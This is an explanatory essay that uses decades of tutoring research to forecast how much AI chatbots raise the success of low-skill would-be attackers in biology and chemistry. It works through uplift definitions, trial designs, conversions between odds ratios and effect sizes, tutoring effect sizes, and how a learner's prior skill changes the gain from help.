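# What tutoring research predicts about AI uplift for low-skill malicious actors

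## What uplift means and why tutoring research bears on it

In AI safety, uplift is the extra success a person has at a task with an AI model, compared with a similar person who has only the internet. The term is used most often in discussions of biological, chemical and cyber attacks, where governments and AI companies worry that a chatbot could give an unskilled person the kind of help that once required a knowledgeable friend. A chatbot can answer basic questions at any hour, however many a novice asks. This raises the questions of how much more a novice can do with that help, and whether an expert, who has less need to ask, gains less.

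Trials that test these questions with people are few and recent. For more than forty years, education researchers have studied a closely related problem by measuring how one-to-one instruction affects learners. Their results cannot replace the trials, but they allow an independent forecast that the trials can then test.

### Novices, control groups and the word itself

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a proposed set of standards, documents disagreement in the field over what "uplift" covers. The research organisation RAND counts any increase in human performance that comes from access to AI. The UK's AI Safety Institute ties the word to harmful real-world tasks and bad actors, while OpenAI has used it for the improvement from one version of a model to the next. The paper also separates uplift, which implies improvement, from a "treatment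 effect", which can be negative. The distinction matters because a trial can find an effect of zero or less.

In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), written largely at Amazon, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) count as uplift only the ability a model adds beyond what public tools already offer. A model can therefore give a correct and alarming answer and still provide no uplift, if the same person would have found the answer with a search engine.

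A novice is a person with little or no training in the field under test, but each study sets its own threshold. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, recruited people with little to no experience of complex biological experiments, but 47 of their 57 participants had a background in science or engineering and could program. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, sought people with minimal laboratory experience. Of their 153 participants, 84% scored ten or less on a 30-point scale of experience in biology, although half were from biological fields. For biology, Gupta and colleagues required at least one relevant college course and excluded anyone who had finished a degree in the subject.

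Company policies set the skill level a little higher. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a threshold for models that significantly help people with "basic technical backgrounds", such as an undergraduate degree in science or engineering. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* defines a novice as anyone with a basic relevant technical background. A recent biology graduate therefore fits Anthropic's description of a low-skilled user but is too well trained for the Amazon study. Comparisons between trials, or between a trial and a company's threshold, need to account for these differences in training.

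A low-skill malicious actor is a novice who intends harm and has no expert helper. The lack of a helper is as important as the lack of training. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), lone actors gain mostly information and troubleshooting help from AI and remain limited by their own expertise and physical execution, whereas organised groups can pool skills and turn information into working capacity. No trial recruits people who intend harm, so students and other volunteers take their place.

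The control group works without the model (or, in tutoring research, without the tutor), and researchers compare the other participants against it. In a randomized trial, chance decides who goes into which group, so differences in talent or motivation tend to even out. Keeping AI away from the control group is difficult. Hong and colleagues blocked language models on the study's laptops and network, but 4 of the 76 people in their control group still reported using AI tools occasionally. Excluding those four changed none of the conclusions. Zhang and colleagues had control participants use a view of Google without its AI summaries. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting such evaluations, warns that the ordinary web now contains AI-written text and that control participants can consult a chatbot after hours. Such exposure to AI makes uplift look smaller than it is. OpenAI avoids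 this problem in principle by defining its baseline as the tools available in 2021, but no trial can now fully recreate those conditions.

### Effect sizes, risk ratios and odds ratios

Tutoring studies and uplift trials report their results in different units. Education researchers usually report an effect size, which is the difference between two groups' average test scores divided by the standard deviation (SD), a measure of how widely individual scores spread around the average. Education Next's *Two-Sigma Tutoring*, a review of the field's most famous claim, cites a 2020 meta-analysis (a pooling of many studies) by Andre Nickow, Philip Oreopoulos and Vincent Quan that put the average effect of tutoring at 0.37 SD. If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of that size moves a learner from the 50th percentile of the untutored group to about the 64th. The two groups still overlap heavily,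 and a randomly chosen tutored learner outscores a randomly chosen untutored one only about six times in ten. An effect of 2 SD would move the average learner to the 98th percentile.

Uplift trials often record only whether a person succeeded, so they need other measures. *Choosing effect measures and computing estimates of effect* (Higgins, Li and Deeks, 2023), a chapter of the standard handbook for medical reviews, sorts these measures into differences and ratios. Two of the ratios matter most for uplift.

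The risk ratio is the success rate of one group divided by that of the other, where "risk" means only the chance of the outcome. If 10 of 100 controls succeed and 20 of 100 people with a model succeed, the risk ratio is 2. The odds ratio instead compares odds, which are successes per failure. In the same example, the odds are 10 to 90 (0.11) for the controls and 20 to 80 (0.25) for the people with a model, so the odds ratio is 2.25. The two ratios are nearly equal when success is rare but can differ widely when it is common. If success rises from 50 in 100 to 80 in 100, the risk ratio is 1.6 and the odds ratio is 4.

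Researchers sometimes report odds ratios as if they were risk ratios. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, 53 of 77 people with a model and 42 of 76 controls succeeded at cell culture, a difference that fell just short of statistical significance. The risk ratio is 1.25 and the odds ratio is 1.79. Zhang and colleagues write in their abstract that novices with models were 4.16 times "more accurate" than controls, but 4.16 is an odds ratio. If controls had answered 30% of questions correctly, an odds ratio of 4.16 would mean 64% correct with a model, which is a large gain but only a little over twice as many correct answers.

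A formula connects the two literatures:

ln(odds ratio) = effect size × π/√3 ≈ 1.81 × effect size

Here ln is the natural logarithm. Chinn proposed the conversion in 2000, and Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) prove it in *An absolute measure of heterogeneity for lnOR in meta-analysis* under two assumptions. The first is that success means passing the same fixed mark on an underlying scale of ability in both groups. The second is that ability within each group follows a logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve with slightly fatter tails than the normal curve.

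If ability is measured in standard deviations and follows a logistic curve, the odds that a member of a group passes are e^(k(m − c)), where m is the group's average, c is the pass mark and k is π/√3. The logarithm of the odds is therefore k(m − c). Subtracting the control group's figure from the helped group's gives the logarithm of the odds ratio. The c cancels, leaving k times the difference between the two averages, which is k times the effect size. The odds ratio is therefore the same for an easy task and a hard one.

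The risk ratio changes with difficulty. The table shows the effect of help worth 0.5 SD, which the formula converts to an odds ratio of 2.48, at four levels of difficulty. The last column repeats the calculation assuming that ability follows a normal curve.

| Success rate without help | Success rate with help (logistic) | Risk ratio (logistic) | Success rate with help (normal) |
|---|---|---|---|
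| 1% | 2.4% | 2.4 | 3.4% |
| 20% | 38% | 1.9 | 37% |
| 50% | 71% | 1.4 | 69% |
| 90% | 96% | 1.06 | 96% |

These rows already give part of the answer to the question about experts. Suppose help improves the ability of a beginner and an expert by the same half a standard deviation. The beginner, who would have succeeded one time in five, nearly doubles the chance of success. The expert, who would have succeeded nine times in ten, has little room to improve, so the risk ratio stays close to 1. A trial that reported only risk ratios would make it look as though experts gained less, even though their ability improved just as much. Finding out whether experts really learn less from the same help requires comparing effect sizes.

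The last column shows that the choice of curve matters a good deal when success is rare. Yang and colleagues describe the conversion as an accurate approximation when ability is normally distributed, and it is accurate for ordinary success rates. But at a success rate of 1%, a gain of half a standard deviation multiplies success by 2.4 on one curve and by 3.4 on the other. Nobody knows the shape of the far tail of ability for a difficult laboratory task, so forecasts for tasks at which almost every novice fails are much less reliable than forecasts for tasks that a fair share of novices can do.

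### Tutoring as a reference class

Tutoring is a reasonable reference class for uplift, meaning a set of past cases from which to forecast a new one. In both situations, a learner works on a task, asks for help when stuck, and immediately gets a reply that addresses the particular difficulty, while the mistake is fresh. Education Next describes two experiments from the early 1980s in which tutors were trained to explain step by step, ask leading questions and correct errors as they arose. Novices can get similar help from a chatbot if they ask for it. Participants in the trial by Hong and colleagues sent an average of 23 prompts a day, and 60% of them uploaded images for the models to analyse.

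AI developers also compare models to what is in effect a human tutor. One criterion Gupta and colleagues use is whether a model's instructions match those of a teacher who has a doctorate in the field and experience explaining complex subjects to non-experts. OpenAI's example of worrying help for novices is the kind of information they would get by dealing directly with subject experts. If a model met that standard, the results good human tutors achieve would be a natural first guess at what it could do for a beginner.

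Tutoring studies and uplift trials also use similar comparison groups. Tutoring studies usually compare tutored pupils with pupils in ordinary lessons, and uplift trials compare AI users with controls who have the whole web apart from AI. Both measure what personal help adds to the help that everyone already has. But a good human tutor notices confusion that the learner has not voiced and decides what comes next, whereas a chatbot mostly responds to what the user thinks to ask. Most tutoring research also studies schoolchildren, not adults.

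Four quantities from the tutoring record bear on the forecast:

- The average effect, which says how far personal help moves a typical learner.
- The dependence on starting skill. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* expects well-resourced groups to gain less in relative terms because they begin from a high level, though it adds that even a modest gain could matter more in their hands.
- The dependence on the type of task, above all whether the learner must write an answer or do something by hand.
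- The dependence on time. Zhang and colleagues allowed up to 13 hours for their longest tasks, and Hong and colleagues ran 39 sessions of four hours each, so a single figure for "the effect of help" would hide a great deal.

Tutoring studies test learners after the tutor has gone, so they measure what learners retained. Uplift trials test people while they still have access to the model. A tutoring effect and an uplift figure therefore measure somewhat different things, even after conversion into the same units, and this mismatch affects every number that follows. The uplift trials have the more relevant design for forecasting misuse, because a malicious actor would keep using the model while working.

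The error in predicting uplift from tutoring results should depend on the task. When the task is to produce a written answer, a novice can copy the model's text without understanding it, so the novice's learning doesn't limit the result. Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often outscored the novices who used them, so some participants would have done better by copying. Tutoring results will probably underestimate uplift on such tasks. Laboratory work is much closer to tutoring, because the novice has to perform the movements the model describes and so must turn some of its help into skill.

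## How tutoring works and how large its effect is

Tutoring builds skill through a short cycle that repeats many times an hour. The learner attempts one step of a problem. If the attempt is wrong, the tutor gives a hint or a correction, and the learner tries again until the step is right. Researchers have recorded and analysed many hours of tutoring and found that most of what happens in this cycle is quite ordinary. This matters for forecasting AI uplift because software can imitate ordinary help.

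### The tutoring cycle

Kurt VanLehn, a computer scientist at Arizona State University who builds tutoring software, reviews this research in *What Do Human Tutors Do*. The tutor runs the session, which usually starts from a list of tasks, often the learner's homework. Arthur Graesser and colleagues analysed 72 one-hour sessions and found that the students never set the agenda.

A tutor and student work through a task in steps. If the student has to find the speed of a roller coaster at the bottom of a drop, choosing the law of physics that applies is one step, and writing an expression for the energy at the top is another. When a student cannot get started, the tutor works through the steps aloud and asks whether they make sense. Once the student can manage a little alone, the tutor lets the student try the steps, offers a hint before a hard one and indicates afterwards whether the attempt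 was right. As the student improves, the tutor stops giving hints and then stops giving feedback. Education researchers call this pattern "model, scaffold, fade". After two or three correct answers to one type of problem, the tutor usually moves on to the next type.

Tutors let few mistakes pass. In one study that VanLehn cites, when students did not immediately catch an error, some corrective exchange followed 95% of the time. The correction can be so tactful that it is hard to notice. The tutors Graesser's group recorded openly acknowledged only 24% of errors, and tutors often just pause or ask a question that leads the student back to the faulty step.

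The diagnosis in the middle of the cycle is shallow. Tutors usually know which pieces of correct knowledge a student still lacks, but they rarely know what false beliefs the student holds or ask questions that would reveal them. Tutoring became more effective when researchers told tutors which pieces were missing, but not when they told tutors about specific misconceptions. Tutors who had worked with the same student for a long time did no better than tutors who rotated between students. After an error, the typical tutor teaches the correct version again, which seems to be enough for most learners. A helper can therefore be useful without knowing much about the person it is helping.

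Much of the benefit of tutoring comes from the learner's own effort. In a 2003 study of tutoring transcripts, VanLehn and colleagues found that students seldom learned anything unless they were stuck, whatever the tutor explained. Once they were stuck, explanations sometimes helped. In *Learning from human tutoring*, Chi, Siler and colleagues had tutors withhold explanations and feedback and use only prompts that kept students talking and thinking. These students learned about as much as those whose tutors could also explain and give feedback.

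Students ask their tutors few questions. Medical students in a demanding physiology course, tutored by typed chat, took the initiative 146 times in 28 hours. Excluding requests for simple confirmation, VanLehn counts about 3.3 real questions an hour. Weak students also judge their own understanding poorly. In one study, 85% of their remarks about whether they understood were positive, compared with 54% for strong students. This is a handicap for any helper that waits for questions. The novices in the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues sent roughly six prompts an hour, close to the rate at which the medical students took the initiative, but the medical students' tutors could also step in unasked.

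### Bloom's two standard deviations

The best-known estimate of this cycle's effect is 2 SD, from Bloom (1984), *The 2 Sigma Problem*. Benjamin Bloom, an educational psychologist at the University of Chicago, reported experiments by two of his doctoral students, Joanne Anania and Arthur Burke. They randomly assigned pupils in grades four, five and eight to one of three conditions for 11 lessons over three weeks. The first group sat in an ordinary class of about 30. The second had the same kind of class plus "mastery learning", in which pupils take a short test, receive correction on what they missed and then take a parallel test. The third had the same tests and corrections, but with a tutor for each pupil or for two or three pupils together.

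The average tutored pupil scored about two standard deviations above the average of the ordinary class. Bloom reported that about 90% of tutored pupils reached a score that only the top 20% of the ordinary class reached, which is consistent with a shift of that size along a bell curve. He thought individual tutoring was too expensive for most societies and asked researchers to find group methods that could match it.

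Paul von Hippel, a policy researcher at the University of Texas, reexamined the two dissertations for Education Next. He found that the experiments were small but well designed and that the 2 SD difference was real. However, tutoring alone had not produced it. Tutored pupils who scored below 80% on a quiz (90% in Burke's study) received feedback on the missed material and took a second quiz, which the ordinary class never had. In Anania's experiment, scores on the second quiz were higher than on the first by 11 percentage points in week one, 20 in week two and 30 in week three. The dissertations therefore contradict Bloom's claim that "the need for corrective work under tutoring is very small". Burke put the extra teaching time at about an hour a week.

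The mastery-learning group had the quizzes and corrections but no tutor, so we can use its results to roughly divide the total effect. That group scored about 1.1 SD above the ordinary class, which leaves about 0.9 SD for the tutor. Kulik and Fletcher (2016), in *Effectiveness of Intelligent Tutoring Systems*, a review of tutoring software, divide it almost the same way, into 1.2 and 0.8. They point out that neither dissertation tested tutoring without mastery learning, so the 0.8 or 0.9 is what a tutor added for pupils who were already getting tests and corrections, and the effect of a tutor alone is unknown.

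Three other features favoured the tutored pupils. Their tutors had special training that the other instructors did not get. Tutoring replaced the class, whereas most real programmes add it to normal classes. The subjects, probability and map-making, were new to the pupils, who were tested on exactly what the three weeks had covered.

Bloom adapted his table of teaching methods from a summary by Herbert Walberg, who put the effect of tutoring at 0.40 SD. Bloom kept that figure but attached it to tutoring by other pupils, and he placed his own students' tutoring estimate, 2.00 SD, at the top of the table.

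### Pooled estimates and the choice of test

Two years before Bloom's essay, Peter Cohen, James Kulik and Chen-Lin Kulik pooled 65 studies of tutoring. Only one, a dissertation with 32 students, reported an effect of 2 SD. Von Hippel gives the paper's average effect as 0.33 SD, while Kulik and Fletcher give 0.40, even though James Kulik also co-wrote the original paper. *Cross-Age Tutoring*, a later review of programmes in which children teach younger children, gives separate averages of 0.29 SD for reading and 0.60 SD for mathematics. It also notes that the tutors in the 65 studies were schoolchildren, which makes the result more impressive in one respect, because they were neither trained teachers nor experts.

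In the same paper, the average effect depended heavily on the test. It was 0.84 SD on narrow tests that researchers wrote to cover what the tutors had taught, and 0.27 SD on broad standardized tests. Bloom's figure also came from narrow tests, so the 0.9 SD that remains of it is close to the average for tests of that kind.

The reason is partly arithmetic. Suppose tutoring on one topic lets pupils answer four more questions correctly. On a short test of that topic, where scores have an SD of five questions, the effect is 0.8. On a long examination covering a whole year, where the SD is 15 questions, the effect is only 0.27, although the pupils have learned the same amount. A narrow test can therefore exaggerate how far a tutor has raised a pupil's general ability, but it fairly measures whether the pupil can now do what the tutor taught.

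The choice of test may also explain why the average has fallen since 2020. That year, a working paper by Nickow, Oreopoulos and Quan, *The Impressive Effects of Tutoring on PreK-12 Learning*, reported 0.37 SD. The published version, *The Promise of Tutoring for PreK–12 Learning* (2024), reports 0.288 SD from 89 randomized trials. The standard error is 0.029, so the average is likely between about 0.23 and 0.34 SD, below the old figure. According to the research digest EdCentral, the published review counted only independent tests, meaning tests that the researchers and programme developers did not write.

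Kraft, Schueler and Falken (2024), in *What Impacts Should We Expect from Tutoring at Scale*, pooled 265 randomized trials, about three times as many as any earlier review, and found an average effect of 0.42 SD. The average is precise, but effects vary widely between programmes. The prediction interval, the range in which the true effect of one further programme would probably fall, ran from −0.31 to 1.16 SD. Some programmes do harm, and others do nearly three times as well as the average. A forecaster who expects help from a new source to be worth 0.4 SD could easily be wrong by more than that in either direction.

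### Software tutors and the interaction plateau

Tutoring software allows a cleaner test of which parts of the cycle matter, because its designers decide exactly when it responds. Answer-based software checks only the final answer. Step-based software responds to each step a learner takes. For example, the physics program Andes turns correct equations green and wrong ones red, and has a button for help with the next step. Substep-based software discusses the reasoning behind a single step, as a human tutor can.

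Many people assumed that finer interaction must work better, so that software would approach a human tutor as it learned to hold a real conversation. VanLehn calls this the "interaction granularity hypothesis" in his slides, *Now that ITS are as effective as human tutors* (2011), where ITS stands for intelligent tutoring systems, the usual name for step-based and substep-based software. His review of the evidence, published the same year, contradicted it. VanLehn (2012), in *Intelligent tutoring systems (ITS) for online learning*, sets out the comparisons:

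| Comparison | Number of results | Average effect (SD) | Share statistically reliable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer-based software against no tutoring | 165 | 0.31 | 40% |
| Step-based software against no tutoring | 28 | 0.76 | 68% |
| Substep-based software against no tutoring | 26 | 0.40 | 54% |
| Human tutors against no tutoring | 10 | 0.79 | 80% |
| Substep-based against step-based software | 11 | 0.16 | 0% |
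| Human tutors against step-based software | 10 | 0.21 | 30% |
| Human tutors against substep-based software | 5 | −0.12 | 0% |

Tutoring that gives feedback on steps has more than twice the effect of tutoring that gives feedback only on answers. Human tutors do little better than step-based software, a pattern VanLehn calls the "interaction plateau".

Substep-based software raised scores by only 0.40 SD compared with no tutoring, well below step-based software, but it came out slightly ahead when researchers compared the two directly. The direct comparisons are the better guide, because the comparisons with no tutoring come from different experiments with different pupils and tests. They also weaken the claim that step-based software fully equals human tutors, and suggest that human tutors keep a small advantage. The direct comparisons put human tutors 0.21 SD ahead, with three of the ten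 results reliable, while the first four rows put them 0.03 SD ahead.

The transcripts suggest that the benefits level off because feedback on each step leaves little for dialogue about the reasoning within a step to fix. If a learner hears only that a five-step solution is wrong, the mistake could be in any of the steps. Feedback on each step shows where it is, and the learner can often correct it with a brief hint. Human tutors could in principle do much more, by looking for misconceptions or leading the student through a Socratic argument, but VanLehn's review of the transcripts found that they rarely do. Good step-based software already provides most of the help that human tutors actually give.

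Such software works only if experts have worked out the acceptable steps in advance. VanLehn illustrates this with two essay questions. A program can help with "Why is the sky blue?" because its designers know which points a good answer contains, but on "Why are the blues popular?" it can correct little beyond the grammar. Language models do not need such a list, and whether they give feedback on each step or only on the final result depends on the user. A novice who reports each step and asks whether it looks right is using something like a step-based tutor, while one who comes back only after the whole attempt has failed is using something closer to an answer-based tutor. In VanLehn's figures, step-based tutors have the larger effect, by more than 0.4 SD.

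Kulik and Fletcher reached a similar overall result from a larger set of studies. In 50 evaluations of intelligent tutoring systems, the median effect was 0.66 SD, enough to move an average pupil from the 50th to the 75th percentile. They again found that the effect depended heavily on whether the evaluators used locally written or standardized tests. They also checked VanLehn's figure of 0.79 SD for human tutors and found that it falls to 0.68 without Anania's dissertation, one of the ten studies behind it.

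Their survey of earlier reviews shows how much one product's results can vary. Early evaluations of Cognitive Tutor, the most widely used of these systems, reported gains of about 1 SD. A later study of middle schools found 0.38 SD, a review of seven studies averaged 0.12 SD, and the US Department of Education's evidence reviewers found an average close to zero across six high-school studies of the algebra version. At least part of the drop comes from how the evaluations were done, since the early ones included locally developed tests and an experienced user of intelligent tutoring programs.

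The measured effect of tutoring can depend as much on what the control group receives as on the test. Kulik and Fletcher cite a review of software tutors in colleges by Saiying Steenbergen-Hu and Harris Cooper. Students with the software scored 0.86 SD above students who had no instruction, 0.37 SD above students in conventional teaching, and 0.25 SD below students with a human tutor. Control participants in an uplift trial still have the web, so they resemble the students in conventional teaching far more than those with no instruction, which makes 0.37 SD the more relevant gain.

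### Large programmes and missed sessions

Tutoring has smaller effects in larger programmes. Across all their trials, Kraft and colleagues found an average effect of 0.55 SD for programmes with fewer than 100 pupils, 0.32 for those with 100 to 399, 0.25 for those with 400 to 999 and 0.14 for those with 1,000 or more. Counting only American programmes and standardized tests, they estimated 0.21 SD for the 400-to-999 group and 0.16 SD for the largest. Only nine of the 265 trials covered 1,000 pupils or more, so the last figure is very imprecise.

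Estimates from studies without random assignment, which cover more pupils, are even smaller. In 2022–23, tutoring and small-group teaching in eight American school districts, with more than 12,000 pupils in total, had estimated effects of 0.03 SD in mathematics and 0.07 SD in reading, neither distinguishable from zero. Nashville's programme, which was well staffed and well attended, had an effect of 0.09 SD in reading and none in mathematics. The British government's evaluators found effects of 0.06 SD or less among primary pupils and none among older ones.

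Kraft and colleagues tested several explanations for the decline, and some of it probably comes from how researchers measure effects. Trials in peer-reviewed journals averaged 0.45 SD, against 0.22 SD elsewhere, which could mean that journals favour positive results, although two other checks for publication bias found little sign of it. An effect in SDs also depends on how much pupils' scores vary. Nine in ten of the studies targeted low-performing pupils, whose scores vary less than those of pupils in general. If the SD is 15 points among all pupils and 10 in the targeted group, a six-point gain is 0.4 SD on the first scale and 0.6 SD on the second. Small programmes may select a more uniform group, which would make their effects look larger. An uplift trial that recruited only novices and reported effects in SDs of their own scores would inflate its result in the same way.

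The rest of the decline looks real. Larger programmes were less likely to offer one-to-one sessions, and the largest planned 27 hours of tutoring per pupil, compared with 39 hours in programmes of 100 to 399 pupils. Such differences between programmes and studies accounted for about 30% of the relationship between size and effect. Small programmes also served more pupils learning English or receiving special education, who may have had more to gain. When Kraft and colleagues looked only at programmes that combined the recommended features, including in-person sessions at least three times a week with no more than three pupils per tutor, the effect fell by 18% from the smallest programmes to the next size up, instead of 42%.

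When tutoring programs fall short, attendance is often the first problem. Education Week (2025) gives the recommended dose as at least three sessions a week, for about 50 hours over a semester, and reports that schools struggle to deliver it. *The Dosage Dilemma* (2026), a study of three ways of delivering tutoring in school, likewise found that participation rarely reaches the intended level. The shortfall was extreme in the private tutoring that four large school districts bought for disadvantaged pupils between 2008 and 2012. As von Hippel recounts, Carolyn Heinrich and colleagues found that pupils got about half an hour a week with a tutor, usually in a group and outside school hours, and that attendance was patchy. At that rate a pupil would need 100 weeks to reach 50 hours. Only Chicago's pupils benefited, by an average of 0.06 SD. Some of the city's most disadvantaged high schools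 then brought in a different provider, Saga Education, which gave its tutors 100 hours of training and had them teach two pupils at a time for 45 minutes every school day. Mathematics scores rose by 0.16 to 0.37 SD.

Tutoring works worst when learners must seek it out, as they must with a chatbot. *Five Years of Tutoring Research*, a review from Stanford University's National Student Support Accelerator, reports that when schools offered free tutoring on demand, most pupils never used it, and those with the greatest need were among the least likely to.

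Most of these figures measure the effect of offering tutoring, whether or not the pupil turned up. If absent pupils gain nothing, the two quantities are related simply:

effect of the offer = share who attend × effect on those who attend

If a tutoring programme raises scores by 0.4 SD for pupils who attend, but only a quarter of those offered it attend, the average effect across everyone offered it is 0.1 SD. A language model trial that counts everyone given access, including those who hardly used the model, also measures the effect of the offer. Someone who has already decided to use a model for some purpose is more like a pupil who attends, so this average will tend to understate what that person gains.

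More hours of tutoring do not guarantee a larger effect. The Stanford review finds that higher doses are associated with larger gains, but Kraft and colleagues found that gains did not rise steadily with total hours after they adjusted for other features of the programmes. Once attendance is regular, what the learner does in the sessions probably matters more than how long the sessions last.

### The range to carry forward

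For the effect of personal help on a typical learner, a forecaster should carry forward a range of about 0.1 to 0.8 SD, with a central value near 0.35. The centre is close to the pooled results for well-run programmes and to the 0.37 SD that college students gained from software over conventional teaching. Three bands cover most of the evidence:

| Effect size | Average learner moves from the 50th percentile to | Typical conditions | Evidence |
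|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.1 SD | 50th–54th | Help that learners seldom use; large groups; broad tests | Heinrich's Chicago result in Education Next; the district studies in Kraft and colleagues |
| 0.3 to 0.4 SD | 62nd–66th | Regular help, one to one or nearly so; broad tests; controls with ordinary teaching | Nickow and colleagues; the college software studies in Kulik and Fletcher |
| 0.7 to 0.8 SD | 76th–79th | Feedback on every step; new material; a test of exactly what the tutor taught | VanLehn; the median in Kulik and Fletcher is slightly lower |

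The effect should be near the top of the range when the learner seeks help after every step, the help addresses the same task on which the learner will be judged, and the control group has little support. It should be near the bottom when the learner rarely asks for help, the outcome depends on many skills that the help did not cover, or the control group can easily find equivalent guidance.

A novice using a chatbot does not fit neatly into any one band. Several reasons for the decline at scale do not apply, because a chatbot needs no recruitment, timetable or transport and can give every user the same amount of attention. The help also focuses narrowly on what the person is trying to do, which raises the estimate. However, use is voluntary, nobody checks steps the novice does not report, and the control group has the internet, all of which lower the estimate. These considerations justify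 starting near the middle and treating the upper band as possible, particularly for tasks where the user can show the model each step.

Bloom's 2 SD estimate does not belong in the range. More than half of it came from quizzes, corrections and second attempts that the ordinary class did not receive. In an uplift trial, both groups can usually try again after a failure, so any gain from second attempts on their own does not add to the difference between the groups.

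## How a learner's starting skill changes the gain

The central estimate of about 0.35 SD is for a typical learner, and most of the learners studied were schoolchildren who had fallen behind. A forecast about misuse needs the gain at particular levels of skill, from people with no training to working experts. Two plausible accounts of how help works give opposite answers about who gains most. If help supplies knowledge that the learner lacks, beginners should gain most, because they lack most. But using help well also takes some knowledge, because a learner has to ask sensible questions, notice wrong answers and connect new facts to familiar ones, so the better prepared should gain more on this account.

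Education researchers call it a "compensation effect" when weaker learners catch up and a "Matthew effect" when the gap widens. The second name comes from the verse in the Gospel of Matthew about giving more to those who already have.

### When guidance stops helping

The argument that beginners gain more from help rests on the limits of working memory, which can handle only a few new items at once. A pupil solving an unfamiliar kind of equation has to search for the next step while keeping the goal and the rules in mind. A worked example, a problem shown with every step of its solution, removes that search so the pupil can study why each step follows. Someone who has solved hundreds of such equations already remembers the steps, so the example is extra text to read and reconcile with a method that works.

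Sweller, Ayres and colleagues (2003) named this pattern in *The expertise reversal effect*. They reviewed the experiments and concluded that techniques that work very well for inexperienced learners can lose their effect, or even do harm, with experienced ones.

Tetzlaff, Simonsmeier, Peters and Brod pooled this research in 2025. According to *One Size Doesn't Fit All*, a commentary for teachers from Learning and the Brain, they found 60 studies with 176 effect sizes and almost 6,000 participants. The studies compared teaching with a lot of support to teaching with little. High support improved results by 0.505 SD for learners with low prior knowledge and worsened them by 0.428 SD for learners with high prior knowledge. If scores follow a bell curve, the extra support moves the average beginner to about the 69th percentile of beginners who had little support, and the average knowledgeable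 learner to about the 33rd percentile of knowledgeable learners who had little support. The effect was strongest in higher education, whose students are closest in age to the participants in uplift trials, and weaker in languages and the humanities.

The negative figure compares more support with less, so it does not mean that an expert would do better with no tutor at all. In these experiments the researcher also decides how much support each learner gets, whereas an expert with a chatbot can skip the explanation or ask a narrower question. Most of the negative effect should therefore disappear when help is optional, and it is reasonable to expect basic guidance to add about nothing for experts.

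In this research, "expertise" means narrow knowledge of a specific task rather than professional mastery, as the Chartered College of Teaching's *Expertise Reversal Effect and its Instructional Implications* explains. In *The expertise reversal effect concerning instructional explanations* (2012), 93 students learned statistical data analysis from an introductory text and a computer program. The researchers made some students "experts" by adding examples and illustrations to their text, then varied whether students received further explanations. The reversal appeared on a test of transfer, which asks learners to apply what they know to new problems, but not on a test of retention, which asks them to remember it.

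So a better introductory text was enough to turn a novice into an "expert", at least for one kind of test. This means a person with a biology degree can still be a beginner at a particular laboratory procedure, and would then benefit from detailed guidance like any other beginner. A complete beginner who practises one step for a few days may no longer need much guidance on that step, but still need it on the next.

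### The knowledge needed to use help

*Domain-specific prior knowledge and learning* (Simonsmeier, Flaig and colleagues, 2021) lists the ways prior knowledge makes learning easier. Prior knowledge directs attention to what matters, makes new information easier to interpret, and lets learners group details into larger units that are easier to remember. Learners who know which strategies work can explore with a purpose. Prior knowledge also helps learners judge whether a source is credible and whether a claim is plausible.

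Nearly all of these apply to a conversation with a chatbot. A person who does not know what a normal result looks like has no reason to ask why theirs is abnormal, even though the model could answer.

Tutoring software logs every click, so researchers can see in detail how people ask for help. The PACT Geometry Tutor, a step-based program for high-school pupils, offers several levels of hints, from general to specific. *Limitations of Student Control* reports that pupils tended to wait a long time before asking for a hint and then concentrate on the most specific one. They rarely opened the program's glossary. LearnLab's *Help abuse* summarises a later study by Aleven and colleagues of a similar geometry program, in which pupils misused the hints on 36% of their actions, or 14% if a burst of rapid requests counts as one action. Typically, a pupil clicked through the hints too fast to read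 them, stopped at the last one, which states exactly what to do next, and then followed it.

*When Students Should Seek Help* links not seeking needed help to worse learning. It lists prior knowledge as one of the factors that affect whether students ask, along with motivation, self-regulation and cognitive load.

This evidence shows that learners in general use help badly. It gives less support to the claim that weak learners use it worse than strong ones. The best support for that claim is the evidence in VanLehn's review that weak students judge their own understanding poorly.

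A pupil who copies the answer from a tutoring program's last hint gets the step right but learns little geometry. Participants in uplift trials can use the model while they work, so when the task is to produce an answer, part of the disadvantage that weak learners show in tutoring studies should disappear.

Starting skill affects whether a learner can detect errors. Experts check the hints in a geometry program before any pupil sees them, so pupils can safely copy them. A language model can be wrong, and a beginner who copies its answer copies its mistakes. How much this hinders the beginner depends on how quickly the task exposes errors. If a computer program fails to run, the user can report the failure and ask again without understanding the cause. If a mistake shows up only after weeks of work, the user has to catch it in the text of the answer, which takes knowledge that a beginner lacks.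 I expect starting skill to matter most in tasks like this.

Prior knowledge can also hinder learning. Simonsmeier and colleagues describe learners who stick to a method that worked before and miss a better one, and learners who misapply correct knowledge from one field to another. Children who have mastered whole numbers, for example, struggle with fractions, which look similar but behave differently.

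Simonsmeier and colleagues pooled 8,776 effect sizes to see which influences are stronger. What learners knew before a lesson correlated fairly strongly with what they knew afterwards (0.534), so people who start ahead tend to finish ahead. That correlation doesn't measure learning, because it would be high even if nobody had learned anything. The correlation between prior knowledge and the gain was close to zero (−0.059), but its 95% prediction interval ran from −0.688 to 0.621. Beginners therefore gain far more in some settings, while well-prepared learners gain far more in others.

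That calculation used the "normalized" gain, which is the improvement divided by the improvement still possible. Some methodologists think this measure is biased against learners who start low. Chance errors in the first test, however, make low scorers appear to improve, because an unlucky score tends to rise the second time. Since these biases work in opposite directions, the near-zero average is weak evidence that gains are equal, but it is good evidence against any general rule that people who know more learn faster.

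### Seven decades of searching for the interaction

Psychologists call a difference like this an aptitude-treatment interaction, meaning that the effect of a teaching method depends on some characteristic of the learner. In 1957 the educational psychologist Lee Cronbach urged his profession to look for such interactions so that schools could match methods to pupils. Similar studies kept finding different interactions, and by 1975 he was calling the search a "hall of mirrors that extends to infinity" (quoted in von Hippel and Schuetze, 2025, *How Not to Fool Ourselves About Heterogeneity of Treatment Effects*).

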